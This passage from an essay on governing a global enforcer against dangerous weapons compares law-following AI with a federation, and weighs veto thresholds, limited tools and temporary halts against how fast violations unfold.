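Law-following AI comes closest to passing the first two tests, but its subjects could do the least if it went wrong. Yunker's federation is furthest from passing them, but gives its subjects the most recourse. The designs in between differ mainly in how many people it takes to stop the enforcer. If any nine of 20 equal members can stop it, nine who want the forbidden weapon can have it, while eight who are being abused cannot end the abuse on their own. Raising the number protects the rule better but makes it harder for victims to stop an abuse, and lowering it does the opposite.

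Giving the enforcer only single-purpose tools partly avoids this problem, because people have less need to stop an enforcer that can do little to them. But it makes the first test harder to pass, since opponents can look for a way around the tools. Keeping the enforcer's forces in pieces mostly makes the second test harder, because it needs time to assemble them and so must learn of a violation earlier.

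A temporary veto would make the conflict less severe. A minority could halt any action by the enforcer for a fixed number of days, but would need much wider support to extend the halt. Victims of a mistake would gain time to present evidence and find allies. Violators would gain the same extra time, which does no harm if their project takes much longer. If a project takes 100 days, inspectors come every 30 days and the response takes 20 days, the halt can safely last up to 49 days. If a weapon takes only three days to make, any halt long enough to be useful would be unsafe. The threats that best justify having an enforcer are therefore the ones that leave the least time to restrain it.
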